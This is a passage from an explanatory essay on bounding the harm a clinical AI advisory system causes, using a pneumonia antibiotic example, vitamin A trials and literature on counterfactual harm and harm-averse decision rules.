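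Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, defend a related rule that Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958. When a treatment raises risk, they take the proportion of people who do well in each arm and carry the ratio of the two over to the new setting. For low-risk patients, that ratio is 95% to 98%, which gives a prediction that 12.8% of them would need intensive care with the AI at the other hospital. Using the more familiar ratio of bad outcomes, 5% to 2%, would give a prediction of 25%. The rule requires monotonicity, which here means that the AI never helps a low-risk patient, and susceptibility to harm must be unrelated to baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these strong assumptions.

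### Three vitamin A trials

Cinelli and Pearl tried their method on three trials of vitamin A supplements for children, two in Indonesia and one in Nepal. They coded survival as 1, so the death rates below are one minus their survival rates.

| Trial | Died with vitamin A | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aceh, Indonesia | 101 of 12,991 (0.78%) | 130 of 12,209 (1.06%) |
| West Java, Indonesia | 186 of 5,775 (3.2%) | 250 of 5,445 (4.6%) |
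| Sarlahi, Nepal | 152 of 14,487 (1.05%) | 210 of 14,143 (1.5%) |

They first used the Aceh trial and West Java's baseline death rate to predict the death rate with vitamin A in West Java. Without assuming monotonicity, they predicted a rate between 0.8% and 3.8%, and the actual rate was 3.2%.

Combining the two Indonesian trials gave much more precise answers. Each trial supplies one equation:

p1 = p0 × (1 − chance of rescue) + (1 − p0) × chance of harm.

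Two trials with different baseline risks give two equations, which determine the two unknown chances. Cinelli and Pearl estimated that vitamin A saves about 35% of children who would otherwise die, with a 95% interval from 21% to 48%. They put its chance of killing a child who would otherwise survive at 0.1%, with an interval from 0 to 0.4%. West Java's results alone are consistent with a harm rate of up to 3.2%, and adding the Aceh trial lowers that limit to about 0.4%. Data from the two trials also gave a predicted death rate of 1.1% with vitamin A in Sarlahi, close to the actual 1.05%.

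Sarlahi was a fairly easy test, because its baseline death rate is close to Aceh's. Cinelli and Pearl also warn against applying the results where measles and diarrhoea aren't the main causes of death. Vitamin A can't save children from most other causes, so the chance of rescue would be lower there.

### Does the chance of harm stay fixed?

The pneumonia trial gives a reason to doubt this, because its changed cases conflict with the assumption that the chances of harm and rescue are the same in both severity groups. The chance of harm is at least 3.1% for low-risk patients but, if the exclusion restriction holds, at most 1.7% for high-risk ones (1.4% divided by the 82% who would have done well under the protocol). The range of 2.8% to 4.6% for the other hospital could therefore be too high if its patients are sicker in the same way.

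It would be more credible if the extra risk had a separate cause. Suppose a flu outbreak sends more patients to intensive care whichever antibiotic they receive. Like the other causes of death in the roulette example, the outbreak needn't affect the AI's chance of harming the remaining patients. But no antibiotic can help the patients with flu, so the chance of rescue would fall and the predicted range for the average effect would no longer hold.

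Cinelli and Pearl discuss an antibiotic that works only against bacteria with a certain gene. Even if the gene is equally common in two populations, the chance of rescue can differ if patients with that strain tend to have a different baseline risk. The same could happen with pneumonia if resistant bacteria were most common in nursing homes, whose residents are also frail.

Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, give a statistical test of the assumption that requires at least three trials for a yes-or-no outcome. With that many trials, two unknown probabilities must satisfy three or more equations, so the data can contradict the assumption. A failed test counts against the assumption, but Wu and Mao stress that passing means only that the data contain no evidence against it. They write that the assumption may fail if trials differ in supportive care, in how well patients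 follow the treatment, or in how the outcome is defined, and these differences affect how similar patients respond. Splitting one trial into random halves doesn't help, because the halves' baseline risks differ only by chance.

Sampling error can also make the method unreliable. Suppose that in a second trial, 1% of low-risk patients need intensive care under the protocol and 4.2% need it with the AI. Combining the two trials gives a chance of harm of 3.4% and a chance of rescue of about 17%. If the rate with the AI had been 4.0% instead, the calculated chance of rescue would be negative, which is impossible, so the hospital would reject the assumption. With 1,000 low-risk patients in each arm, an estimate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, three times the difference between 4.0% and 4.2%.

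### When the developer updates the AI

Developers often replace AI models after a trial, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. After an update, the consistency condition no longer links the trial's results to the system in use.

Much of the old trial may still be usable if the hospital can run the new version on the trial patients' records. Suppose it finds the following.

| New version's choice | Patients per 10,000 | Most it could harm |
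|---|---|---|
| The protocol's antibiotic | 8,300 | 0 |
| The old version's antibiotic, where it differed from the protocol's | 1,600 | 180 |
| An antibiotic that neither of them chose | 100 | 100 |

Under the exclusion restriction, the new version can't harm patients in the first row. Patients like those in the second row received the same choice in the AI arm, and 180 of them per 10,000 needed intensive care. Nobody like the patients in the third row received the new choice, so all 100 might do badly on it. The upper limit on H for the new version is therefore 180 + 100 = 280 per 10,000, or 2.8%.

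In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) use this kind of matching to bound average outcomes under a new model when the AI advises people. They also account for users trusting a more reliable model more, which means the same alert could have different effects depending on which model raised it. They therefore assume that, for any given output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome for the patient, and that a neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model is running.

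In one of their examples, a model raises an alert when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. If an update raises the threshold and makes the alerts more reliable, the trial gives a useful limit on how badly patients could do, because it includes patients with and without alerts at all the relevant scores. If the update lowers the threshold, some patients will get alerts at scores where nobody in the trial did, so the trial puts no limits on their outcomes.

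A trial that includes two models can test both assumptions. If they hold, patients for whom the models give the same output should do at least as well with the better model, and equally well when that output is neutral. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trials with several models. But these tests compare average outcomes, and the assumption about better models is doubtful for individual patients. A doctor who trusts a model because it is usually right may also be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

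Better accuracy doesn't prove that an update is safe, either. In Chen and Oberst's simulation, 48% of patients survive with a new model that predicts disease correctly in 62.5% of cases, while 71% survive with another that is correct in only 47.5%. The more accurate model raises alerts about obviously ill patients, whom doctors are already watching.

### When users change

Doctors may follow an AI's advice more readily after months of use, or tire of its alerts and ignore them. Either change makes access to the AI a different treatment from the one tested in the trial, even though the AI itself is the same.

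In the earlier example, doctors followed the AI in 1,200 of its 2,000 disagreements with the protocol, and access to the advice harmed 30 patients per 10,000. If they started following it in all 2,000, access would harm 120 per 10,000. Average outcomes might still improve, because the doctors would also accept more good advice. If they began ignoring the AI, both the harm and the benefit would disappear, unless reading the advice wasted time.

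*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of long-term use into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. The immediate effect compares a doctor who sees the advice for the first time today with one who has never seen it. The habituation effect compares a doctor who has had the advice all along with one who sees it for the first time today. If the immediate effect is harmful and the habituation effect is beneficial, doctors probably need time to learn to use the system, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before doctors use it on patients.

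A trial that randomizes each decision separately can get the long-term effect wrong, because every doctor sees the advice in only some cases and gets used to it more slowly. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, doctors agree with the AI more often as they gain experience. If the AI is right 90% of the time and constant use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial that showed the advice in half of all cases would underestimate the gain in correct decisions by 8 points. The Dane County bail trial also randomized individual cases. Wang and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis found no sign that seeing the PSA in one case affected judges' later decisions, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

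They propose a "stepped double wedge" design to separate these effects. Some doctors always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered times, and others stop at staggered times. After deployment, logging how often doctors follow the AI when they disagree with it can provide a simpler warning. If that share rises from 60% to 90%, the trial's results no longer describe how doctors use the AI. Their framework assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision. A large language model's answers depend on the user's prompts and may adapt to the user, so the AI's behavior and the doctors' behavior can change at the same time.

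### When the comparator changes

Doctors who rely on an AI may lose some of their own skill. If they do, and the comparator is an unaided doctor, p0 rises after the trial. Suppose 2% of low-risk patients needed intensive care with unaided doctors during the trial, but 4% would now, while the figure with the AI is still 5%. The lower limit on harm for these patients has fallen from 3% to 1%, even though their outcomes with the AI have not improved.

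Both figures can be correct because they apply to different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to withdraw the AI needs to know how its doctors would manage without it now, while one deciding whether to adopt it needs to compare it with doctors who have never used it. The adoption decision should also count the patients who will do worse if the system goes offline.

Wang and Baiocchi measure this loss of skill with what they call the skilling effect, which compares doctors who have just lost access to the AI with doctors who never had it. If the first group does worse, the doctors have lost skill. They describe the evidence on whether this happens as nascent. After a full rollout, there may be no doctors left who have never used the AI, so a hospital has to plan the comparison before the rollout.

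A fixed protocol can become outdated even though it doesn't change. If bacteria become resistant to the antibiotic it recommends, p0 rises. Laboratory tests for resistance could reveal this, and so could the outcomes of patients whose treatment the AI doesn't change.

### When everyone follows the same advice

In a trial, the AI might be used for only half the patients, who might be a small fraction of the patients in the region. After deployment, it could be used for almost everyone. If it gives thousands of patients the same antibiotic, resistance could spread and affect people it never treated. Wang and Baiocchi also mention AI systems whose advice uses up scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds.

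The assumption of no interference then fails. A patient no longer has a single Y(1), because the outcome with the AI depends on how many other people have it. A hospital that compared only its own patients would miss this, because the AI could raise the risk for patients in both arms.

To detect interference, researchers can give the AI to different shares of patients at different hospitals. If patients assigned to the protocol do worse at hospitals where most others are assigned to the AI, the AI is affecting people it doesn't treat. Researchers could also randomize whole hospitals, so that Y(1) is a patient's outcome if everyone at the hospital has the AI and Y(0) is the outcome if nobody does. The usual bounds then apply to these potential outcomes, provided that hospitals don't affect one another. That condition holds when the interference comes from competition for beds, but not when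 it comes from bacteria, which spread between hospitals.

### Tightening the bounds with data from elsewhere

A second dataset can lower the upper limit even if it doesn't record who had the AI. *Tightening Bounds on Probabilities of Causation By Merging Datasets* (Sani and Mastakouri, 2023) combines a trial with a dataset that records the same outcome and some other characteristic or treatment.

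Suppose a second study recorded a genetic marker and whether each patient needed intensive care. A random half of its patients had the AI and the rest had the protocol, but the researchers didn't record which patients had which. Of every 10,000 patients, 400 have the marker, and 75% of those need intensive care. That 75% is the average of their risks with the AI and under the protocol, so the two risks add up to 150%.

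This sum is enough to lower the limit, even though no study has measured either risk for patients with the marker. Within the group, H can't exceed p1 or 1 − p0, and if the risks add up to 150%, then 1 − p0 is 50 percentage points less than p1. At least 200 of these 400 patients therefore do badly with the AI without being harmed by it. The upper limit calculated from the pneumonia trial's arm risks falls from 800 to 600 per 10,000.

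As with other baseline characteristics, this works for rare outcomes only if they are common in some group. The method never raises the lower limit, because the average of the two risks doesn't show which is larger. The basic version also requires that the marker is independent of who gets the AI, that the marker and the AI are equally common in both studies, and that patients with the same marker and treatment have the same risk in each. Sani and Mastakouri call the equal-frequency requirement very restrictive and show how to relax part of it.

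### Monitoring without a comparator arm

Once the clinic uses the AI for every patient, the hospital can still run the protocol silently and record which cases the AI changes. It can use the trial data to predict what it should find.

| What the hospital can monitor | Expected from the trial | What a different figure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that the AI changes | 20% in each severity group | The AI or the patients have changed |
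| Intensive care among unchanged low-risk cases | 2% | Baseline risk has changed, or the AI has other effects on care |
| Intensive care among unchanged high-risk cases | 12% | The same |
| Intensive care among changed low-risk cases | 17% | The AI's choices or the patients have changed |
| Intensive care among changed high-risk cases | 7% | The same |

Unchanged cases partly replace the missing comparator arm, because these patients receive the same treatment they would under the protocol. If their outcomes get worse, the protocol's results have probably got worse too, at least for patients like them.

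Monitoring also provides a new upper limit on harm that doesn't depend on transport from the trial. Of every 10,000 patients in the clinic, the hospital should find 300 changed cases who need intensive care (272 low-risk and 28 high-risk). If the exclusion restriction holds, the AI can't have harmed anyone else, so H is at most 3.0%. If the count rises to 400 the following year, the upper limit rises to 4.0%.

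The lower limit can't be updated this way, because it depends on how changed cases would have fared under the protocol. Suppose the protocol's antibiotic stops working for low-risk changed cases, and 17% of them would now need intensive care if they received it. The lower limit would fall to zero, but the hospital would still see 17% of these cases need intensive care with the AI, as before.

To keep checking the lower limit, the hospital would have to continue a small trial, which it could limit to changed cases because only their treatment differs. Out of 10,000 patients in the clinic, 1,600 are low-risk changed cases. If the hospital randomly assigned 160 of these to the protocol, it would expect about 3 of them to need intensive care, compared with about 245 of the other 1,440. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, small enough to show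 that the AI was still harming low-risk patients.

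## Should a bound on harm decide whether the AI is used?

A bound on harm can settle whether a hospital should use an AI system, but only after the hospital decides how much worse it is to cause a bad outcome than to fail to prevent one. The upper or lower bound alone is then often enough to make the decision. Statisticians disagree about whether hospitals should distinguish between causing a bad outcome and failing to prevent one at all, and some think hospitals need only the average risks within groups of similar patients.

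### The harm-averse rule

If a hospital cares only about how many patients end up in intensive care, it should use the AI whenever the net benefit is positive. An AI that prevents 1,000 admissions and causes 800 is then exactly as good as one that prevents 200 and causes none. A harm-averse hospital prefers the second. Its harm aversion, λ, is the extra weight it gives to each admission the AI causes, and it uses the AI only if

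B > (1 + λ)H.

Subtracting H from both sides gives

net benefit > λH.

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary rule. With λ = 1, the AI has to prevent more than two admissions for each one it causes, and with λ = 4, more than five.

The rule is a special case of one that Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed in *Counterfactual Harm*. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. Harm is the utility the person lost because the AI didn't take some default action, or zero if the default would have been no better. Under their rule, the best action has the highest expected value of utility minus λ times harm. For a yes-or-no outcome, with the comparator as the default, this gives the inequality above.

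Richens and colleagues illustrate the idea with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 20% of patients die, but Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it. Treatment 1 scores higher for any λ above zero, and Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer it too.

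But a trial couldn't distinguish these treatments. For both, 20% die with the treatment and 50% without it, so the limits on H are 0 and 20%. We know the two harm rates only because the example specifies how each treatment works.

Harm aversion also differs from a general dislike of risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, though the amount varies widely. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalizes variability never makes the trade, and may cancel the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, because it doesn't count losses she would have had anyway as harm it caused.

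### One end of the bounds can be enough

Watson and Beckers point out that a hospital doesn't need to know H to apply the rule. It can justify using the AI if the upper limit on H is below the net benefit divided by λ, and rule the AI out if the lower limit is at or above that figure.

| Who gets the AI, and what the hospital knows | Net benefit | Limits on H | Justified if λ is | Ruled out if λ is |
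|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, trial totals only | 2% | 0 to 8% | below 0.25 | – |
| Everyone, severity and changed cases | 2% | 1.5% to 2.4% | below 0.83 | 1.33 or more |
| High-risk only, severity and changed cases | 3.5% | 0 to 0.7% | below 5 | – |
| Low-risk only, severity and changed cases | −1.5% | 1.5% to 1.7% | – | 0 or more |

All percentages in the table are shares of the trial's 10,000 patients. The totals alone justify using the AI only if the hospital's aversion to harm is very low. The narrower limits raise the threshold for this aversion to 0.83 and rule out the AI from 1.33 upwards, leaving the decision open in between.

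Using the AI only for high-risk patients is better at every λ, because it prevents more admissions on balance and harms fewer people. In the worst case, the AI would cause 70 admissions per 10,000 and prevent 420, or six for each one it causes, so the hospital can justify using it for any λ below 5.

The thresholds of 0.83 and 5 depend on the exclusion restriction. Without it, the AI could have harmed all 550 high-risk patients who were admitted, and the threshold of 5 would fall to 0.64. The threshold of 1.33 for ruling the AI out doesn't depend on the restriction, because the lower limit comes from the risks within the severity groups.

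Accounting for sampling error lowers these thresholds considerably. If the trial had 2,000 patients in each arm and the hospital required the lower end of a 95% interval for net benefit minus λ times the upper limit to be above zero, the threshold would fall from 5 to about 2.3 for high-risk patients and from 0.83 to about 0.09 for everyone. When the average benefit is modest, this requirement can be met only if harm aversion is low or the trial is very large.

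### When the limits leave the decision open

Suppose the hospital has λ = 1 and must choose between using the AI for everyone and for nobody. The net benefit minus H is then between −40 and +50 admissions prevented per 10,000 patients, so the limits don't show whether using the AI is worthwhile.

A cautious hospital could judge each option by its worst case. It would then reject the AI, because the AI's worst case is below zero and the protocol's value is zero by definition. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, warn that relying on bounds in this way can be conservative.

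Another approach is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. Regret is how much worse the chosen option turns out to be than the best one would have been. The hospital could lose up to 40 by using the AI and miss a gain of up to 50 by rejecting it, so it uses the AI.

In general, the largest regret from using the AI is λ times the upper limit on H, minus the net benefit. The largest regret from rejecting it is the net benefit minus λ times the lower limit. The first is smaller when

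net benefit > λ × (lower limit + upper limit) / 2.

Minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as assuming that H is at the midpoint of its range. The midpoint is 1.95% in the hospital's case, so the hospital uses the AI if λ is below about 1.03. With the totals alone, the midpoint is 4% and the threshold for λ is 0.5.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, report that Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang recommend minimax regret for harm-averse decisions. They note that this rule departs from classical decision theory, which picks the option with the highest expected utility. The data don't show that the midpoint of the bounds is more likely than any other value within them, so a hospital that uses this rule should say that it chose the AI without knowing whether the AI met the harm-averse standard.

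A hospital could instead set a cap on harm and look for the best policy that meets it. This is a form of policy learning, the search for a rule about whom to treat. With a cap of 1% on the upper limit for H, the hospital would use the AI only for high-risk patients, since using it for all patients could harm up to 2.4% of them. With a cap of 0.5%, it would have to keep the protocol for everyone.

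Under a cap of zero, the hospital would almost always have to use the comparator. It could use the AI for a group only if none of the group's changed cases did badly, and even then only if it ignored sampling error. A weaker constraint requires that no recognizable group does worse on average. Using the AI only for high-risk patients meets this constraint, but using it for everyone doesn't.

### Training an AI to avoid harm

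Richens and colleagues argue that an AI can't reliably avoid harm unless it can reason about what would have happened otherwise. They call a training objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome that followed. Standard machine learning, including training on human feedback, uses such objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action would be at least as good for the person on average and cause less harm.

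"Counterfactual Harm" (Richens et al., 2022) proves that, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make an AI that maximizes the objective take a strictly harmful action, even if its developers retrain it under the new conditions. An AI that maximizes utility minus λ times harm never takes such an action. The proof requires at least two actions besides the default, and outcomes must matter enough to the person that no action is preferable to another regardless of how either turns out.

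For example, suppose a developer penalizes deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after Treatment 1, so the AI learns to choose Treatment 1. Now suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that Treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%. Because 20% of patients still die after each treatment, the outcome data used for retraining are unchanged, and the AI keeps choosing Treatment 1 even though it is now the harmful one.

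But an AI that reasons about harm would also have to find out about the swap, and no trial of the two treatments could reveal it. In the theorem, this AI avoids harm because it has the correct causal model of the new conditions. With the old model, it would make the same mistake as the other AI. Richens and colleagues assume the causal model is known and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, though they also discuss upper bounds on harm when the model is unknown.

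The proof shows only that a harmful change exists, and such a change might be very unlikely. The result is narrower if the objective is the person's own utility, because the AI always picks an action with the best average outcome, and another action can be at least as good only if it ties. An AI that minimized admissions in the pneumonia trial would already use the protocol for low-risk patients, without any counterfactual reasoning.

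An objective that differs from the person's utility can lead to a worse choice even when the options aren't tied. Richens and colleagues show this with a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on data from randomized trials. If patients' symptoms varied widely without the drug and less at higher doses, an objective that penalized variability would lead to a dose that was less effective on average and more harmful.

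In the original model, the most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day, and a harm aversion of 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average effect. But these figures depend on the model's assumption that the random part of a patient's result is the same at every dose. As with the patient simulators described earlier, trial data can't test that assumption.

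An AI that followed the harm-averse rule would need its own estimate of H. Regulators might want to infer that estimate from the AI's choices, but they could learn only a little. Suppose an AI with λ = 1 chooses its own antibiotic over the protocol's for high-risk patients, and correctly estimates that this lowers their risk from 18% to 11%. The choice shows only that its estimate of H for these patients was below 7%. If λ were zero, the choice would reveal nothing about that estimate. Two AIs could therefore agree on the risks of every treatment and make the same choices, even though one estimated much more harm than the other.

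### Do averages within groups already cover harm?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that average effects hide harm that should influence decisions. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) reports that Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm as well as the average effect. They interpret "first, do no harm" as giving more weight to harm.

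Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm if doctors adopt it. They defend the ordinary rule of giving a treatment if patients do better with it on average. They object partly because the data almost never determine H.

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm is the kind H counts. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment that has worse expected results than the alternative for patients with the same relevant features. In the pneumonia trial, using the AI for low-risk patients is interventionist harm because it raises their risk from 2% to 5%. Using it for high-risk patients is not interventionist harm, even though up to 1.4% of them may end up in intensive care because the AI was used.

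They argue that the second meaning is closer to medical practice. If a large trial shows that two drugs work equally well on average, a doctor can prescribe either and meet the standard of care. Some patients would have done better on the other drug, but nobody would normally accuse the doctor of violating "do no harm".

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud claim that the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful. The bounds described earlier help explain this. The lower limit on H rises above zero only if some group does worse on average with the AI, whether we use baseline characteristics or records of what doctors chose. The pneumonia hospital could therefore stop using the AI for low-risk patients without calculating H.

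This agreement doesn't extend to every decision, because it concerns the lower limit, and a harm-averse hospital also needs the upper one. If its λ is 3, the hospital can't justify using the AI from the severity groups alone, even for high-risk patients, because the threshold is 0.64. Adding the log of changed cases raises the threshold to 5, so the hospital can then justify using the AI for them. A hospital that followed average risks would have used the AI for these patients from the start, so the upper limit is useful only to a hospital that already thinks caused harm deserves extra weight.

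Watson and Beckers reply to the objection that H is unknown by reworking one of Dawid and Senn's examples. It has the same trial as Watson and Beckers' example described earlier, with a net benefit of 28%, but different records. Of 100 patients who chose for themselves, 70 took the treatment and 20 of them recovered, while 10 of the other 30 recovered. Dawid and Senn use the example to show that H remains unknown even with these records.

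The same calculation as before still limits H to 12%, because treatment can harm at most 11 of those who chose it and at most 1 of the others. With λ = 2, the value Dawid and Senn use, treatment is justified if H is below 14%, so the 12% limit is enough to justify it.

Other data would leave the decision open. With the records from Watson and Beckers' example, the upper limit on harm is 16% and the threshold for λ is 1.75. Assuming stochastic monotonicity would raise the threshold to 2.44, so a doctor with λ = 2 could decide only by making an assumption that goes beyond the data.

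When a hospital has just two options, it can't account for caused harm using only quantities that a trial can determine exactly, according to a proof by Koch and Imai that Koch and colleagues cite. The data determine a rule's expected value in every population only if the rule's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With two options, any such rule ranks them in the same order as some ordinary rule that ignores what would have happened otherwise. A hospital choosing between the AI and the protocol therefore has to rely on H, which it usually knows only within limits, to distinguish caused harm from other bad outcomes.

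### Does the rule favour the comparator?

Sarvet and Stensrud also object that the harm-averse rule treats two equally good decisions differently. If one patient would die only if treated and another only if untreated, the right decision for each saves a life, but the rule gives more weight to sparing the first than to rescuing the second. It treats giving the treatment as an action and withholding it as an omission.

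That distinction is hard to apply to the pneumonia hospital, because both the AI and the protocol choose an antibiotic. Suppose λ is 2. If the hospital currently uses the protocol, it will not adopt the AI for everyone, because the AI harms at least 1.5% of patients and the rule allows less than 1%. If it already uses the AI for everyone, it will not switch back, because the protocol has worse results on average. Two hospitals with identical patients and values could therefore make opposite choices, and the one that kept the protocol would have 200 more admissions per 10,000 patients.

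Watson and Beckers describe the rule as requiring a new treatment to meet a higher standard than the existing one, and take that premise as given. If hospitals know less about new systems, that is a reason to demand better evidence, which confidence intervals already reflect. It doesn't explain why an admission caused by the new system should count for more once the evidence is good.

Koch and colleagues discuss Gelman and Mikhaeil's starker objection, which uses Russian roulette. One revolver kills 1 player in 6 and another kills 1 in 7. Of 42 players, the first kills 7 and the second kills 6, so the second is clearly better. But if the outcomes are independent, switching to the second revolver saves 6 players and kills 5 who would have lived. The net benefit is 1 life and the harm is 5 deaths, so anyone with a λ above 0.2 would keep the deadlier revolver.

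Koch and colleagues reply that the same preference can be reasonable elsewhere. Suppose that cash bail would prevent 6 of 42 arrested people from being rearrested but cause 5 others to be rearrested. A judge who is reluctant to use the state's power against people might release them all, even though bail would lower the number of rearrests. But cash bail burdens everyone who has to pay it, which makes the example less convincing. An ordinary rule can take that burden into account without depending on what would have happened otherwise.

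The roulette example also shows how much H can depend on chance. If players swapped the first revolver for an identical one, 5 in 36 (about 14%) would die who would otherwise have lived. Switching to the safer revolver "harms" 5 in 42 (about 12%). Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm rate of a treatment that has no effect as a reference point when choosing λ. Someone who thinks of harm as damage to people who were certain to be fine should choose a lower λ when outcomes involve chance.

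Beckers and colleagues criticize both sides. They think Mueller and Pearl's proposal generalizes the rule Dawid and Senn defend, since the two coincide when λ is zero. But they also think Richens and colleagues define harm wrongly, and that Mueller and Pearl's proposal has the same problems. One problem is that Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, even when better treatments are available.

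In the example of the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, not zero. This matches the 20% who die with Treatment 1 multiplied by the 80% chance that Treatment 2 would have cured them. They find that Treatment 2 harms 20%, which is everyone who dies with it. Treatment 1 does better in both analyses, but the difference in harm shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. For an AI, the harm figure would depend on the alternatives available to the hospital as well as the comparator in the trial.

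Beckers and colleagues also measure how bad a harm is. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome with utility below a default level, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. The amount of harm is the gap in utility between the actual outcome and either the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Failing to give somebody an unusually good result therefore doesn't count as harm. Someone has to choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues say further research should investigate what determines it.

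A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the same three researchers had questioned whether it is always right to add up individual harms weighted by their probabilities. *Quantifying Harm* compares two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. H is 1% for both, but most people would judge the second policy more harshly. In the pneumonia trial, the overall H would not show a hospital that at least 150 of the patients whom the AI harmed were low-risk and no more than 70 were high-risk.

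### Rankings that run in a circle

In a reply to the idea of counterfactual harm, Sawant and Stensrud use their tuberculosis example to show that harm comparisons can be inconsistent when there are several options. Their rule is to switch to a new treatment if it helps at least as many patients as it harms. The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, infection that resists strong drugs, infection that resists only weak drugs, latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

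| New treatment | Existing treatment | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics | None | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| No treatment | Weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

A doctor who follows this rule switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. The rule approves all three switches wherever the true shares lie within their limits, so uncertainty about the bounds does not cause this cycle.

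The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients do better or worse but ignores by how much. If we score the outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three treatments average 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by such averages, which cannot produce a circle.

The harm-averse rule can't produce this circle when the outcome is yes-or-no. It approves a switch only if B is larger than H, so each approved switch makes bad outcomes less frequent, and a series of them can't lead back to the starting version. A hospital that judged successive versions of its AI by intensive care admissions alone would avoid this problem. If it also distinguished long stays from short ones, but counted only how many patients did better or worse, it could end up back at a version it had already replaced.

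Measuring the size of each harm and benefit also prevents the circle. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, when both are measured in units of utility. Every switch that the graded version of their rule approves therefore raises expected utility. In the tuberculosis example, the three expected utilities are equal, so a doctor with a λ above zero would always keep the treatment already in use, and the rule would still favour the comparator. The result also depends on the scores, and someone who thought death much worse than the other outcomes would score it much lower.

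Fixing the comparator is another way out. If we compare every treatment with the same baseline, each gets a single score, and the scores can't form a circle. The ranking then depends on the baseline:

| Fixed comparator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong | None | Weak |
| Strong antibiotics | Weak | Strong | None |
| Weak antibiotics | None | Weak | Strong |

Each treatment comes first under one baseline and last under another, although some neighbouring treatments tie if the true shares are at the ends of their ranges. A fixed baseline is reasonable if there is a good reason to choose it, such as a legal standard of care. Otherwise, whoever chooses the baseline determines which treatment comes first.

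Koch and colleagues defend harm-averse preferences against the charge that they are inherently inconsistent. They prove that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including the one that forbids circular preferences. This requires people to rank complete descriptions of what would happen under every option, not just the outcomes that actually occur. They accept that circular preferences can arise when people compare options two at a time.

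For tuberculosis, we could score each treatment by comparing it with each of the other two and adding up the shares helped minus the shares harmed. If outcomes under the different treatments are independent, the scores are +2/9 for no treatment, 0 for strong antibiotics and −2/9 for weak antibiotics. This ranking isn't circular, but it depends on which treatments are on the list. If weak antibiotics became unavailable, strong antibiotics would move ahead of no treatment, even though neither had changed.
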